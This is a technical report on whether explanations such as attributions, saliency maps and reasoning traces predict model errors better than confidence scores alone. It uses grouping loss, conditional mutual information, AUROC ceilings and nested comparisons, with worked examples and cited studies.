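# Do explanations predict model errors better than confidence scores alone?

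## What does it mean to predict errors beyond confidence?

Machine-learning models usually report a confidence score with each prediction. In most cases, this score is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. It helps predict errors to some extent, since low-confidence predictions tend to be wrong more often. Many systems also supply an explanation. How much the explanation helps someone predict errors when they already have the confidence score is an empirical question.

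Suppose a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) reads two patients' records and diagnoses flu in both, each time with a probability of 80%. The explanation for the first diagnosis puts most of the weight on sneezing and a headache, while the explanation for the second puts most of it on the patient's ID number. Most readers would trust the second diagnosis less, but they might be mistaken. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions a dataset in which the patient ID correlated heavily with the outcome. On such data, a prediction based on the ID will often be right, at least until the hospital changes its numbering. The plausibility of an explanation is therefore not enough to show whether it helps predict errors beyond confidence. To test that, one has to collect many predictions made at 80%, group them by their explanations, and compare the groups'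 error rates.

This report uses "explanation" broadly, for anything a system offers as an account of a single prediction. An attribution gives each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a score for its contribution. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, produces attributions. In their example of a flu diagnosis, "sneeze" and "headache" count in favour and "no fatigue" counts against. A saliency map is an attribution drawn on an image. Other systems show similar training examples, such as the three old radiographs closest to the new one, with their diagnoses. A rationale is a short written justification, such as a note that an email is spam because the sender wants a bank password. A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its final answer, such as the lines of arithmetic that lead to a total.

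### The quantity in question

Let W equal 1 if a prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let C be the confidence score and Z the explanation. Imagine someone who already knows C. By how much, on average, does their uncertainty about W shrink when they also learn Z? Information theory has a name for this amount, the conditional mutual information between W and Z given C:

I(W; Z | C) = H(W | C) − H(W | C, Z)

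H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a prediction that is wrong with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 bit when p is one half. H(W | C) averages this entropy over groups of predictions with the same confidence, and H(W | C, Z) averages it over the smaller groups that share both confidence and explanation. The difference H(W | C) − H(W | C, Z) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when, at each level of confidence, errors are equally common whatever the explanation.

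Researchers build error predictors, which are scores or trained classifiers that estimate whether a given prediction is wrong. An explanation's contribution beyond confidence is how much the predictor improves when it receives the explanation as well as the confidence score. A study's result depends partly on the kind of predictor it fits, because a simple model may be unable to use information that is present in its inputs.

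An explanation may add information to a confidence score even if it adds none to the input and prediction. It is usually a function of those two, so it cannot contain anything about the world that they lack. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from such an explanation. But I(W; Z | C) conditions only on confidence, a single number computed from, say, a hundred thousand pixels, which discards nearly all the information in them. An explanation may restore some of that information, but the theorem does not establish how much, if any.

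### Measures of error prediction

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. This is a property of groups of answers, and it doesn't guarantee that confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors. Confidence can also separate right and wrong answers perfectly while being badly calibrated, as when every right answer gets 0.52 and every wrong one gets 0.51. For this reason, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) treats calibration and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones as independent requirements.

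The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Some papers, including *ShiftGuard* (2026), treat errors as the positive class and use a score that rises with risk, which gives the same number. This AUROC differs from the one medical papers report, which measures how well a classifier separates ill patients from healthy ones.

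An AUROC for errors also depends on which errors the model makes. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that alters the classifier also changes which predictions are errors, and can raise its score by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. Computing attributions after a prediction doesn't change it, but generating a reasoning trace can change the answer, so a fair comparison has to hold the answers fixed.

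A risk-coverage curve is closer to how people use such scores. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) builds one for cervical smears by keeping the most confident fraction of predictions (the coverage), deferring the rest, and recording the error rate among those kept (the risk). Repeating this for every fraction traces the curve. A smaller area under it is better, but a more accurate model will have a lower curve even if its confidence ranks errors no better.

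For error prediction, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and W, so lower is better. It depends on the values of the probabilities, not just their order, so it can disagree with measures of ranking. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), an estimator of an object detector's mistakes received the detector's internal features in addition to its outputs. These features are not explanations, but the comparison has the same form. With the features, ranking improved for three types of error in all 16 experimental conditions, but the Brier score improved in only 4.

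### A worked example

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, all at 0.8 confidence, and 800 are right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the explanations come in two recognisable types, strong and weak, with 500 of each. Predictions with strong explanations are right 95% of the time (475 right, 25 wrong), and those with weak explanations are right 65% of the time (325 right, 175 wrong).

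Someone who sees only the confidence score faces a 20% chance of error in every case, which is 0.722 bits of uncertainty. Someone who also sees the explanation faces 0.286 bits in the strong half and 0.934 in the weak half, or 0.610 on average. The explanation therefore reduces uncertainty by about 0.11 bits on average, some 15% of the original amount. Uncertainty rises in the weak half because its 35% error rate is closer to 50% than the overall 20% rate is.

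A constant error estimate of 0.2 has an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Using each half's own error rate as the estimate gives 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for one half and 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 for the other, for a mean of 0.1375. The improvement of 0.0225 is the square of 0.15, the difference between each half's accuracy and the overall 80%.

The AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong prediction, that are ranked in the correct order, with ties counted as half. There are 800 × 200 = 160,000 such pairs. Under confidence alone every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. With the explanation, 475 × 175 = 83,125 pairs are in the correct order, with the right prediction in the strong half and the wrong one in the weak half. In another 68,750 pairs both predictions are in the same half and tie, so they count as 34,375. The AUROC is then 117,500 / 160,000, or about 0.73.

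| Measure | Confidence alone | Confidence and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about W | 0.722 bits | 0.610 bits |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1375 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Error rate when keeping half | 20% | 5% |
| Error rate when keeping three quarters | 20% | 15% |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In this example, the explanation helps a reviewer choose which 500 cases to check, but it does not correct any answers. Even in the weak half, the model is right more often than not, so being in that half is not enough reason to change an answer. The strong half still contains 25 errors that neither the confidence score nor the explanation flags.

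The example favors explanations because all its predictions have the same confidence, so the AUROC starts at 0.5 and can rise a lot. Real confidence scores vary and usually rank errors better than chance, which leaves less room for improvement. The 2025 article *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes that in medical models, even a marker with a statistically significant effect may barely change the AUROC when the existing model is already good. A small rise in AUROC is therefore weak evidence that an explanation contains nothing new.

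Hidden groups like the two halves do occur in practice. The part of a confidence score's loss that they cause is called its grouping loss, and Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) set out to estimate it in *Beyond calibration*. More recently, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that look for hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements in generated text. For every model, accuracy at a given confidence depended on the type of hallucination. When two GPT-6 models were the judges, their errors fell most often in the highest confidence bin, much as their correct decisions did.

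### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that explanations "reveal errors" can mean that they are related to errors, that they predict errors better than confidence does, or that combining them with confidence predicts errors better than confidence alone. Studies have tested each of these claims, but people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

The easiest evidence to find is that an explanation is related to errors. *U-Space* (2026) reports that wrong answers came with longer reasoning traces than correct ones on all four of its benchmarks. The median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long, although the two distributions overlapped a good deal. This association doesn't show whether the model's confidence would have flagged the same answers.

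A stricter test is whether a score predicts errors better than confidence does when each is used alone. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced a "trust score" built from training examples. The score is the distance from the new case to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class. A low score means that the case lies closer to training examples from another class. The paper found that the trust score identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own confidence on low- and medium-dimensional data, but was less successful on high-dimensional data.

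To find out whether an explanation improves error prediction beyond confidence, one has to compare an error predictor that uses both with one built the same way from confidence alone. Medical statisticians have argued for years for this kind of nested comparison when assessing new blood tests and tumour markers. In *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) explain that the relevant comparison is between the established variables and those variables plus the new marker, not between the established variables and the marker alone. *Beyond Molecular Classification*, a 2026 review of markers for endometrial cancer, likewise separates a marker's association with outcomes from the improvement it brings to a prediction model.

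An explanation that holds more information about errors than confidence does must also add to confidence, because the two together cannot hold less than the explanation alone. But an explanation that holds less information than confidence may still add to it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a linguistic example with a hypothetical signal that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Such words are fairly rare, so the signal alone predicts parts of speech worse than the word does, yet it supplies the information the word lacks. Similarly, an explanation that revealed only the mistakes a model makes with high confidence could predict errors worse than confidence does overall, but still add information by revealing mistakes that confidence misses.

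An explanation can even be unrelated to errors overall and still improve on error predictions made from confidence alone. Say half of all predictions have 0.9 confidence and half have 0.7, and some feature appears in half of the explanations at each level. At 0.9, predictions with the feature are always right and those without it are right 80% of the time. At 0.7, predictions with the feature are right 60% of the time and those without it 80%. Averaged over both levels, accuracy is 80% with or without the feature, so the feature helps predict errors only when combined with confidence.

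Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, answered all three questions on the same predictions. They trained a convolutional network on radiographs from an American hospital and measured how strongly its saliency maps concentrated on the chest. Among the findings that the network flagged in radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi, this concentration predicted errors better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.618. The network's decision margin, a confidence score based on the distance from the threshold for flagging a finding, reached 0.685. Adding the saliency measure to an error predictor based on confidence, fitted at the American hospital, lowered the AUROC by 0.023 because the weight learned there had the wrong sign for the Hanoi data. When they refitted the predictor on the Hanoi data, adding the saliency measure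 raised the AUROC by 0.009, but the confidence interval included zero.

The same signal may also add information beyond confidence in some settings but not in others. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) studied whether an image classifier keeps its answer when an image is slightly rotated, blurred or similarly changed. This consistency is a second score, not an explanation. On clean images, it was nearly redundant with confidence. Among images with the same decision margin, the size of the shift in the model's outputs predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515. On images corrupted by noise, where confidence was misleading, the consistency score added information.

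For anyone deciding when to rely on a model, the relevant figure is how much an explanation improves error prediction over the confidence score alone, since the score is normally already available. An explanation takes computation to produce and time to read, and it can affect people even when it is uninformative. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) became more confident after seeing explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone.

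The value of the added information depends on the alternative to relying on the model. Guo and colleagues use a biopsy decision in which one option has a fixed payoff and the other is a gamble, and the same scheme fits the worked example above. Suppose relying on a right prediction is worth 1, relying on a wrong one is worth 0, and sending the case to a specialist is worth 0.75 after costs. With confidence alone, the best policy is to rely on the model every time, which averages 0.80. With the explanation, the best policy is to rely on the model for the strong half and refer the weak half, which averages 0.85. If referral were worth only 0.60, the best policy would be to rely on the model for both halves, and the 0.11 bits would not change any decision.

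## How much can confidence leave unexplained?

The worked example assumed that predictions made at 80% confidence split into two halves with different error rates. An explanation can improve error prediction only if a real model's predictions also have different error rates at the same confidence, and the size of these differences limits how much any explanation can add. To measure the differences, statisticians split the loss of a confidence score into three parts.

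### Three parts of the loss

Let R equal 1 if a prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that R = 1 − W. The Brier score of the confidence C is the average of (C − R)². Let A be the accuracy among all predictions with the same confidence, and let Q be the chance that one particular prediction is right, given its whole input. Then:

E[(C − R)²] = E[(C − A)²] + E[(A − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The calibration loss, E[(C − A)²], is the penalty for miscalibration, such as reporting 90% on answers that are right 80% of the time. The grouping loss, E[(A − Q)²], measures how much the true chance of being right varies among predictions with equal confidence. The irreducible loss, E[Q(1 − Q)], remains even for someone who knows Q for every prediction.

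Recalibration replaces each confidence value with another, for instance every 0.9 with 0.8. Predictions that shared a score still share one afterwards, so recalibration can remove the calibration loss but cannot reduce the other two parts. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model is right 80% of the time and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Lowering its reported confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 makes it perfectly calibrated, yet anyone who knew which questions involved the conversion could still predict every error. The table compares this case with the earlier worked example, assuming that all predictions within each half of that example have the same chance of being right.

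| Case | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak halves, reported at 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |
| Strong and weak halves, reported at 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |
| Minutes and hours, reported at 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Minutes and hours, reported at 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

The two models have identical Brier scores before and after recalibration, and a calibration check doesn't distinguish them either. But an ideal explanation could remove all of one model's remaining loss and only a seventh of the other's.

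Recalibration can raise the grouping loss. Suppose answers at 0.6 confidence are right 70% of the time and an equal number at 0.7 are right 60% of the time. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that cannot reverse the order of scores, gives both groups 0.65. The new score is calibrated, but merging the two groups adds 0.0025 to the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the increase always equals the variance in accuracy among the merged scores, so recalibration that merges no scores leaves the grouping loss unchanged.

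The grouping loss is also the upper limit on what an explanation can add. With the log loss in place of the Brier score, it becomes I(W; X | C), the information that the input X holds about errors beyond confidence. If a fixed model and a fixed procedure compute the explanation Z from the input, then

I(W; X | C) = I(W; Z | C) + I(W; X | C, Z)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the explanation's contribution I(W; Z | C) cannot exceed the grouping loss.

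### Estimates of grouping loss

Nobody observes Q directly, because each input normally comes with a single outcome. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They sort predictions into 15 bins by confidence. Within each bin, they train a decision tree on the network's activations just before its final layer to divide the inputs into regions where the model tends to be right or wrong. They then measure the accuracy in each region on a separate half of the data. If a bin has 70% accuracy overall but consists of two equal regions with 60% and 80%, its grouping loss is at least 0.01, because the estimate leaves out any differences within each region.

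The method subtracts estimates of two effects that would otherwise inflate the estimated grouping loss. First, measured accuracy varies between small regions by chance. With 30 predictions per region and a true accuracy of 70% everywhere, chance alone would create an apparent grouping loss of about 0.007, which is larger than some of the paper's estimates. Second, each bin combines slightly different confidence scores, so those scores already explain some of the variation within it.

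On the standard ImageNet validation photographs, the team found almost no grouping loss in any of the image classifiers they tested, with estimates between −0.007 and 0.003 (the corrections can push an estimate below zero). The same networks did worse on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. ConvNeXt Tiny, a convolutional network, had a grouping loss of 0.036 on this collection, about twice its calibration loss of 0.017. Isotonic recalibration reduced the calibration loss to zero, but the grouping loss was then 0.039. A vision transformer with nearly the same accuracy had about half as much grouping loss, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how large the loss is. Some of the variation came from the type of rendition, since the networks did better than average on sketches and worse on embroidery and tattoos.

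Text classification showed a similar contrast. BART, a language model tested on sorting questions by topic, had no measurable grouping loss on topics from its training and 0.015 on new ones. Both results suggest that an explanation could add more when a model meets unfamiliar inputs. An explanation might still add something on familiar inputs, because a lower bound near zero may only mean that the tree missed the relevant groups.

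In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models that generate answers. They asked LLaMA, Mistral and Mixtral models for people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. The confidence score was either a probability that the model stated in words or how consistent its answers were when it was asked repeatedly. For Mistral-7B's answers about birth dates, consistency looked well calibrated overall. But when the answers were split by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

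The paper reports 17 combinations of model, confidence score and question type. Isotonic recalibration removed at least 95% of the calibration loss in all of them, but grouping loss rose in ten and fell in six. After recalibration, grouping loss made up about 4% of the remaining Brier score in the median combination. It made up more than a quarter in the two highest cases, both involving composers, and almost zero in the lowest. When Chen and colleagues recalibrated separately within groups found by a decision tree, the Brier score improved further in all 17. On long-form, open-ended questions, recalibrating by group had no advantage.

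More recently, Dey and colleagues tested four language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on yes/no questions (the BoolQ benchmark) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC Challenge). The confidence score was the probability of the chosen answer, rescaled over the allowed options. They trained an error predictor on the models' internal activations and option probabilities, then fitted an order-preserving function of the confidence score to the predictor's output as closely as they could. Compared with this function, the predictor itself lowered the Brier score by 0.0121 to 0.0169 for all four models on BoolQ, but on ARC only one model showed a clear gain, of 0.0101. Gains of this size would arise if answers with the same confidence split into two equal halves, with accuracies 10 to 13 percentage points above and below their average. Some of the gain may come from requiring the function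 to preserve the order of scores, so these figures are not pure estimates of grouping loss.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) introduced lower-bound estimators designed to work with fewer labelled examples.

Reducing grouping loss may not lead to better decisions. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that replacing a score with the true average outcome among cases that share its region and score gives decisions with a better expected payoff than recalibration alone. In practice one has to estimate those averages, and the estimates can lead to worse decisions. For one of the models that Dey and colleagues tested on ARC, the richer predictor led to worse choices about which answers to send for review than the score alone, at every review cost they tried.

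All these estimates are probably far below the theoretical limit. If a question has a settled answer, such as "Who founded Microsoft?", and a model always gives the same reply, that reply is either right or wrong, so Q is 0 or 1. The irreducible loss is then zero, and all the loss that remains after perfect recalibration is grouping loss. The measured values are much smaller because they include only the differences that a decision tree or a small classifier could find from a limited number of labelled examples. An explanation might reveal more or fewer of these differences than those methods did.

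### The data-processing objection

A common objection is that an attribution cannot contain anything new. Guo and colleagues' result implies that an observer with the input, the model and unlimited computing power gains nothing from it. The underlying theorem is the data-processing inequality. If Z is calculated from X alone, it contains no information about W that X lacks, so I(W; Z | X) = 0.

The argument also covers explanations with a random element. LIME draws random variations of the input, but those draws are unrelated to whether the original prediction was right. A sampled reasoning trace likewise adds nothing for an unlimited observer who already has the input and the final answer. But if the model uses a search engine while it reasons, its trace may contain facts that were in neither the input nor the model, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

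For an observer who sees only C, the theorem is a weak constraint, because I(W; Z | X) = 0 is compatible with any value of I(W; Z | C) from zero up to the grouping loss. In the minutes-and-hours example, an attribution that weighted the word "minutes" heavily in exactly the questions that need a conversion would remove all 0.722 bits of uncertainty about errors, while one that only restated the confidence score as a coloured bar would remove none. The inequality does not distinguish between these attributions, because both are functions of the input.

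The objection does weaken a stronger claim, that explanations are a uniquely good source of information about errors. Searching the questions for the word "minutes" would work just as well as the attribution. Some other function of the input could add whatever an explanation adds to confidence, and internal activations or simple features of the input may take less computation. So even if an explanation predicts errors better than confidence does, this doesn't show that its explanatory content was responsible.

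Real observers also have limited time and computing power, even when they have the input. Hewitt and colleagues answer a parallel objection to the study of neural networks' internal representations by comparing an encrypted document with its plain text. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Similarly, a doctor may have the whole radiograph on screen and still learn something from a map of the regions that drove the diagnosis. This practical kind of information, called usable information, depends on who or what is making the prediction.

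### What an explanation can contain

A confidence score does not show which parts of the input a prediction relies on. A classifier may give two photographs of a cow the same probability, relying on the animal's head in one and the grass in the other. If it is wrong more often when it relies on the grass, an attribution can identify those less reliable predictions. But part of an attribution may repeat the confidence score. In some image networks, the values of the saliency map add up to the raw score for the class, so only their arrangement adds new information.

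Some explanations also include the results of extra model queries. To explain one prediction, LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and records how the output changes. If two predictions both have 80% confidence, one may stay the same when almost any word is deleted, while the other changes sharply when a single word is removed. The original run of the model doesn't show this difference. Extra queries don't always add information, however, as Kalita and Singh's results on clean images showed.

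Explanations by example show training cases similar to the one being predicted. A probability of 80% does not show whether the model learned from hundreds of similar cases or none, or whether the most similar cases have a different label from the one it predicted. These examples also add nothing for an observer with the model, the training set and unlimited computing power, but the person who receives a prediction seldom has access to the training set or the time to search it.

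Finally, unlike a bare probability, an explanation gives people something to compare with their own knowledge of what should matter, as with the diagnosis that rested on a patient's ID number. With enough labelled predictions, an error predictor could learn, without any medical knowledge, which explanations accompany mistakes. Outside knowledge is therefore most valuable when labels are scarce, but it can be wrong.

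The model's full set of probabilities may already contain some of this information. A classifier might give its first choice 50% and its second 49%, or give its first choice 50% and spread the rest over fifty classes. The error rates in these two cases may differ even though the top probability is the same. The ImageNet estimates of grouping loss use only the top probability, so the other 999 might account for some of the estimated loss.

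Dey and colleagues tested this point for language models by comparing their richer predictor with one that used all the option probabilities and the identity of the chosen option. Internal activations gave a clear improvement in only two of eight comparisons, both on BoolQ, where the Brier score improved by 0.008 and 0.011. The other six were inconclusive. On a yes/no test, the option probabilities add little to the confidence score except which answer the model chose, so even knowing that answer may improve error prediction. If a study compares an explanation with the top probability alone, the explanation may therefore appear useful because of information that was already in the model's ordinary output.

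### The limit set by guessing

On multiple-choice tests, luck places a further limit on error prediction. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, derives it from a simple model of test-taking. Suppose a language model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses uniformly at random on the rest. If c is the chance of guessing correctly, its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives

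K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

An ideal signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one. But if lucky and unlucky guesses look alike, it can rank a lucky guess above a wrong answer only half the time. A share K/a of the correct answers comes from knowledge and the remaining (1 − K)c/a from luck, so the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + (1 − K)c / (2a)

Althoubi applies this to Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model's accuracy was 0.386 and chance is 0.25, so K = 0.136/0.75, or about 0.181. Per 1,000 questions, it would know 181 answers and guess 819, getting 205 right and 614 wrong. More than half of its 386 correct answers would be lucky guesses. The ceiling is 0.470 + 0.265 = 0.735.

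The confidence score in this study was the agreement among eight answers sampled for each question, and its AUROC for Gemma-3-12B was 0.605. Measured against the ceiling rather than a perfect AUROC of 1, the score achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance, and an explanation could add at most 0.13. The score fell below its ceiling by at least 0.094 in all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark in the study.

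The AUROC ceiling depends heavily on the question format and the model's accuracy. With the same accuracy of 0.386 on ten-option questions, it would be 0.91, because lucky guesses are rarer. A model that gets 95% of four-option questions right has a ceiling of 0.99, so guessing hardly matters for strong models. AUROCs from tests with different formats or accuracies are therefore not directly comparable.

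Althoubi argues that it is safe to assume a model either knows an answer or guesses, since partial knowledge would only lower the ceiling. That holds when a model does at least as well as chance on every question, but some questions mislead a model into the same wrong answer every time. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the model knows 300, guesses on 344 and is misled on 356. Its accuracy is still 0.386, because a quarter of the guesses succeed. A signal that only ranked the known answers above all the others would reach an AUROC of 0.89, well above the supposed limit of 0.735.

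Some of the study's data point in this direction. When Gemma-3-12B gave at least two wrong answers to the same GPQA question, two of those answers matched 62% of the time on average, whereas independent random guesses among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. But the model might have settled on one arbitrary guess per question, which would produce matching errors without any systematic misconception.

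The ceiling also applies only to signals that do not distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. A chemist who reads a model's written reasoning may spot an impossible reaction and reject the answer, even if the model's own outputs give no sign of an error. The limit then depends on the chemist's knowledge as well as on what the model has learned.

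## How is the increment measured, and what inflates it?

The grouping loss limits how much any explanation can add to a confidence score. To measure how much one kind of explanation adds for one model, researchers run a nested comparison of two error predictors, one that uses confidence alone and one that also uses the explanation. The gain from the explanation, or increment over confidence, can be very small. In Hanoi, Chapagai and colleagues measured an increment of 0.009 in AUROC. A minor flaw in the comparison can produce an increment of that size even when the explanation adds nothing.

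### The nested comparison, step by step

1. Run the model on labelled inputs and record each answer, its confidence and whether it is right. The model must not have trained on these inputs, because it makes unusually few errors on its training data.
2. Produce an explanation for each prediction without changing the answer, and turn it into numbers. A saliency map might become the share of attribution that falls on the lungs, and a reasoning trace might become its length in words.
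3. Divide the predictions into a fitting part and a test part. Everything about one patient, or every answer to one problem, goes into the same part.
4. On the fitting part, train one error predictor on confidence and another on confidence and the explanation features. Both should be the same type of model, with the same settings.
5. Score both on the test part, using the same measures for each.
6. Draw patients or problems from the test part at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Recompute the difference between the two scores, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval.

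Chapagai and colleagues followed much the same steps. Each decision concerned one finding, such as an enlarged heart, on one radiograph. Their baseline used two confidence measures, the decision margin and the change in the network's output when they mirrored the image. The explanation feature was the share of attribution inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. They split the American hospital's test patients into halves of 3,080 and 3,081, fitted two logistic regressions on the first half and compared them on the second. The network flagged 9,296 findings in the second half, of which 5,908 were wrong. Adding the explanation feature raised the AUROC by 0.0022, with an interval from −0.0011 to 0.0052.

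They resampled patients because a single radiograph contributes twelve decisions, and many patients had several radiographs. Decisions about one patient tend to be right or wrong together, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. They also computed both AUROCs on each resample. An unusually easy resample raises both, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that chance variation.

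This kind of interval reflects only random variation in the test sample. It treats the two fitted predictors as fixed, although a different fitting sample would have given them different weights. This second source of uncertainty can be large when the fitting sample is small.

### Usable information

The conditional mutual information I(W; Z | C) is what an ideal observer would gain from the explanation. A study can only measure what some family of predictors gains, such as all logistic regressions or all decision trees of a certain depth. This quantity is usable information, or V-information, where V stands for the family. The uncertainty about errors that remains for the best predictor in V is

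H_V(W | C) = the minimum, over predictors f in V, of E[−log₂ f(W | C)]

Here f(W | C) is the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. The average of −log₂ f is the log loss, in bits. The increment is

H_V(W | C) − H_V(W | C, Z)

The estimated increment is the held-out log loss of the predictor without the explanation minus that of the predictor with it. Hewitt and colleagues, who extended usable information to comparisons with a baseline, call this method conditional probing. They used it to study what information about a word a language model's inner layers contain beyond the word's identity. To keep the two predictors alike, they gave the baseline zeros in place of the layer's activations.

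If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. A smaller family can miss some of it. In the earlier example of a feature that helps predict errors only when combined with confidence, an ideal observer gains 0.071 bits. A logistic regression with one term for confidence and one for the feature gains nothing, because the feature's opposite effects at high and low confidence cancel out and its best weight is zero. Adding a term for their interaction recovers all 0.071 bits. A null result therefore applies only to the family of predictors the study used.

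The largest family isn't necessarily best. Hewitt and colleagues note that simpler families have tighter bounds on the estimation error, and they recommend choosing the family for reasons outside the theory. For example, if a hospital would deploy a logistic regression, the relevant increment is the one a logistic regression can obtain. The increment estimated on held-out data can even be negative if the richer predictor has fitted noise.

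Subtracting one signal's separate score from the other's shows only which signal is better to use if you can use just one. In the example above, confidence alone provides 0.047 bits about errors and the feature alone provides none, so subtraction gives −0.047, but the true increment is +0.071.

The two calculations also differ on real data. For the second layer of ELMo, an older language model, Hewitt and colleagues found 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech by subtraction and 0.20 by conditional probing. In theory, the conditional figure can't be lower, because a predictor with both inputs can ignore the baseline. But for sentiment at ELMo's first layer, it was lower, at 0.17 bits against 0.18. This can only come from imperfect fitting or sampling, which suggests that differences of about 0.01 bits deserve some suspicion.

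Few studies of explanations and errors seem to report increments in bits. Hewitt and colleagues use bits, but to measure information about linguistic properties. Chapagai and colleagues report the AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve, and Dey and colleagues used the Brier score to compare language models. An AUROC cannot be converted into bits without the underlying predictions, so it is hard to say what share of the remaining uncertainty any of these signals removed.

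### Estimating mutual information directly

Some methods estimate mutual information without an explicit error predictor, typically by training a neural network to maximise a lower bound on it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on every such bound. If a method uses N samples to compute a lower bound that holds with 99% probability for any data distribution, and N is at least 50, then the computed bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

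Rare events cause part of the difficulty. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of never occurring in N samples, but it can dominate the averages of exponentials that some popular estimators use. A bound that holds for every distribution has to allow for such missing events.

With 2,000 samples, the limit is about 20 nats, or 29 bits. That is a serious obstacle when two variables share hundreds of bits, as two halves of an image might. Whether a prediction is right or wrong carries at most 1 bit, so the limit does not prevent measuring an increment over confidence. However, the increments of interest may be hundredths of a bit, and a direct estimator's error can easily be larger.

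As an alternative, McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies by the log loss of fitted models and subtracting one from the other. When the models predict errors and the baseline uses only confidence, this is the nested comparison again. They caution that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. Each log loss exceeds the true entropy by however much its predictor falls short of the ideal one, so the measured increment is too low if the predictor with the explanation falls further short and too high if the confidence-only predictor does. Several of the false increments described below arise because the confidence-only predictor falls further short.

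### Significance tests for nested predictors

The likelihood-ratio test is the usual way to check whether explanations add predictive information to confidence scores. One fits two predictors to the same data, the first using confidence alone and the second using confidence plus the explanation features. One then divides the probability the second gives to the observed outcomes by the probability the first gives, and doubles the logarithm of the result. If the explanation features add no information, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each feature.

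The likelihood-ratio statistic rescales the increment. If log loss on the fitting data falls by an average of d bits per prediction over N predictions, the statistic is 2N × 0.693 × d. For one added feature and 2,000 predictions, the 5% significance threshold of 3.84 corresponds to a drop of only 0.0014 bits per prediction, so a negligible gain can be highly significant when N is large.

The likelihood-ratio test relies on a chi-square distribution that is accurate only for large samples. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulated adding a useless marker to fifteen others. At the 5% level, the test declared it significant 10.3% of the time with 90 patients and 5.5% of the time with 960.

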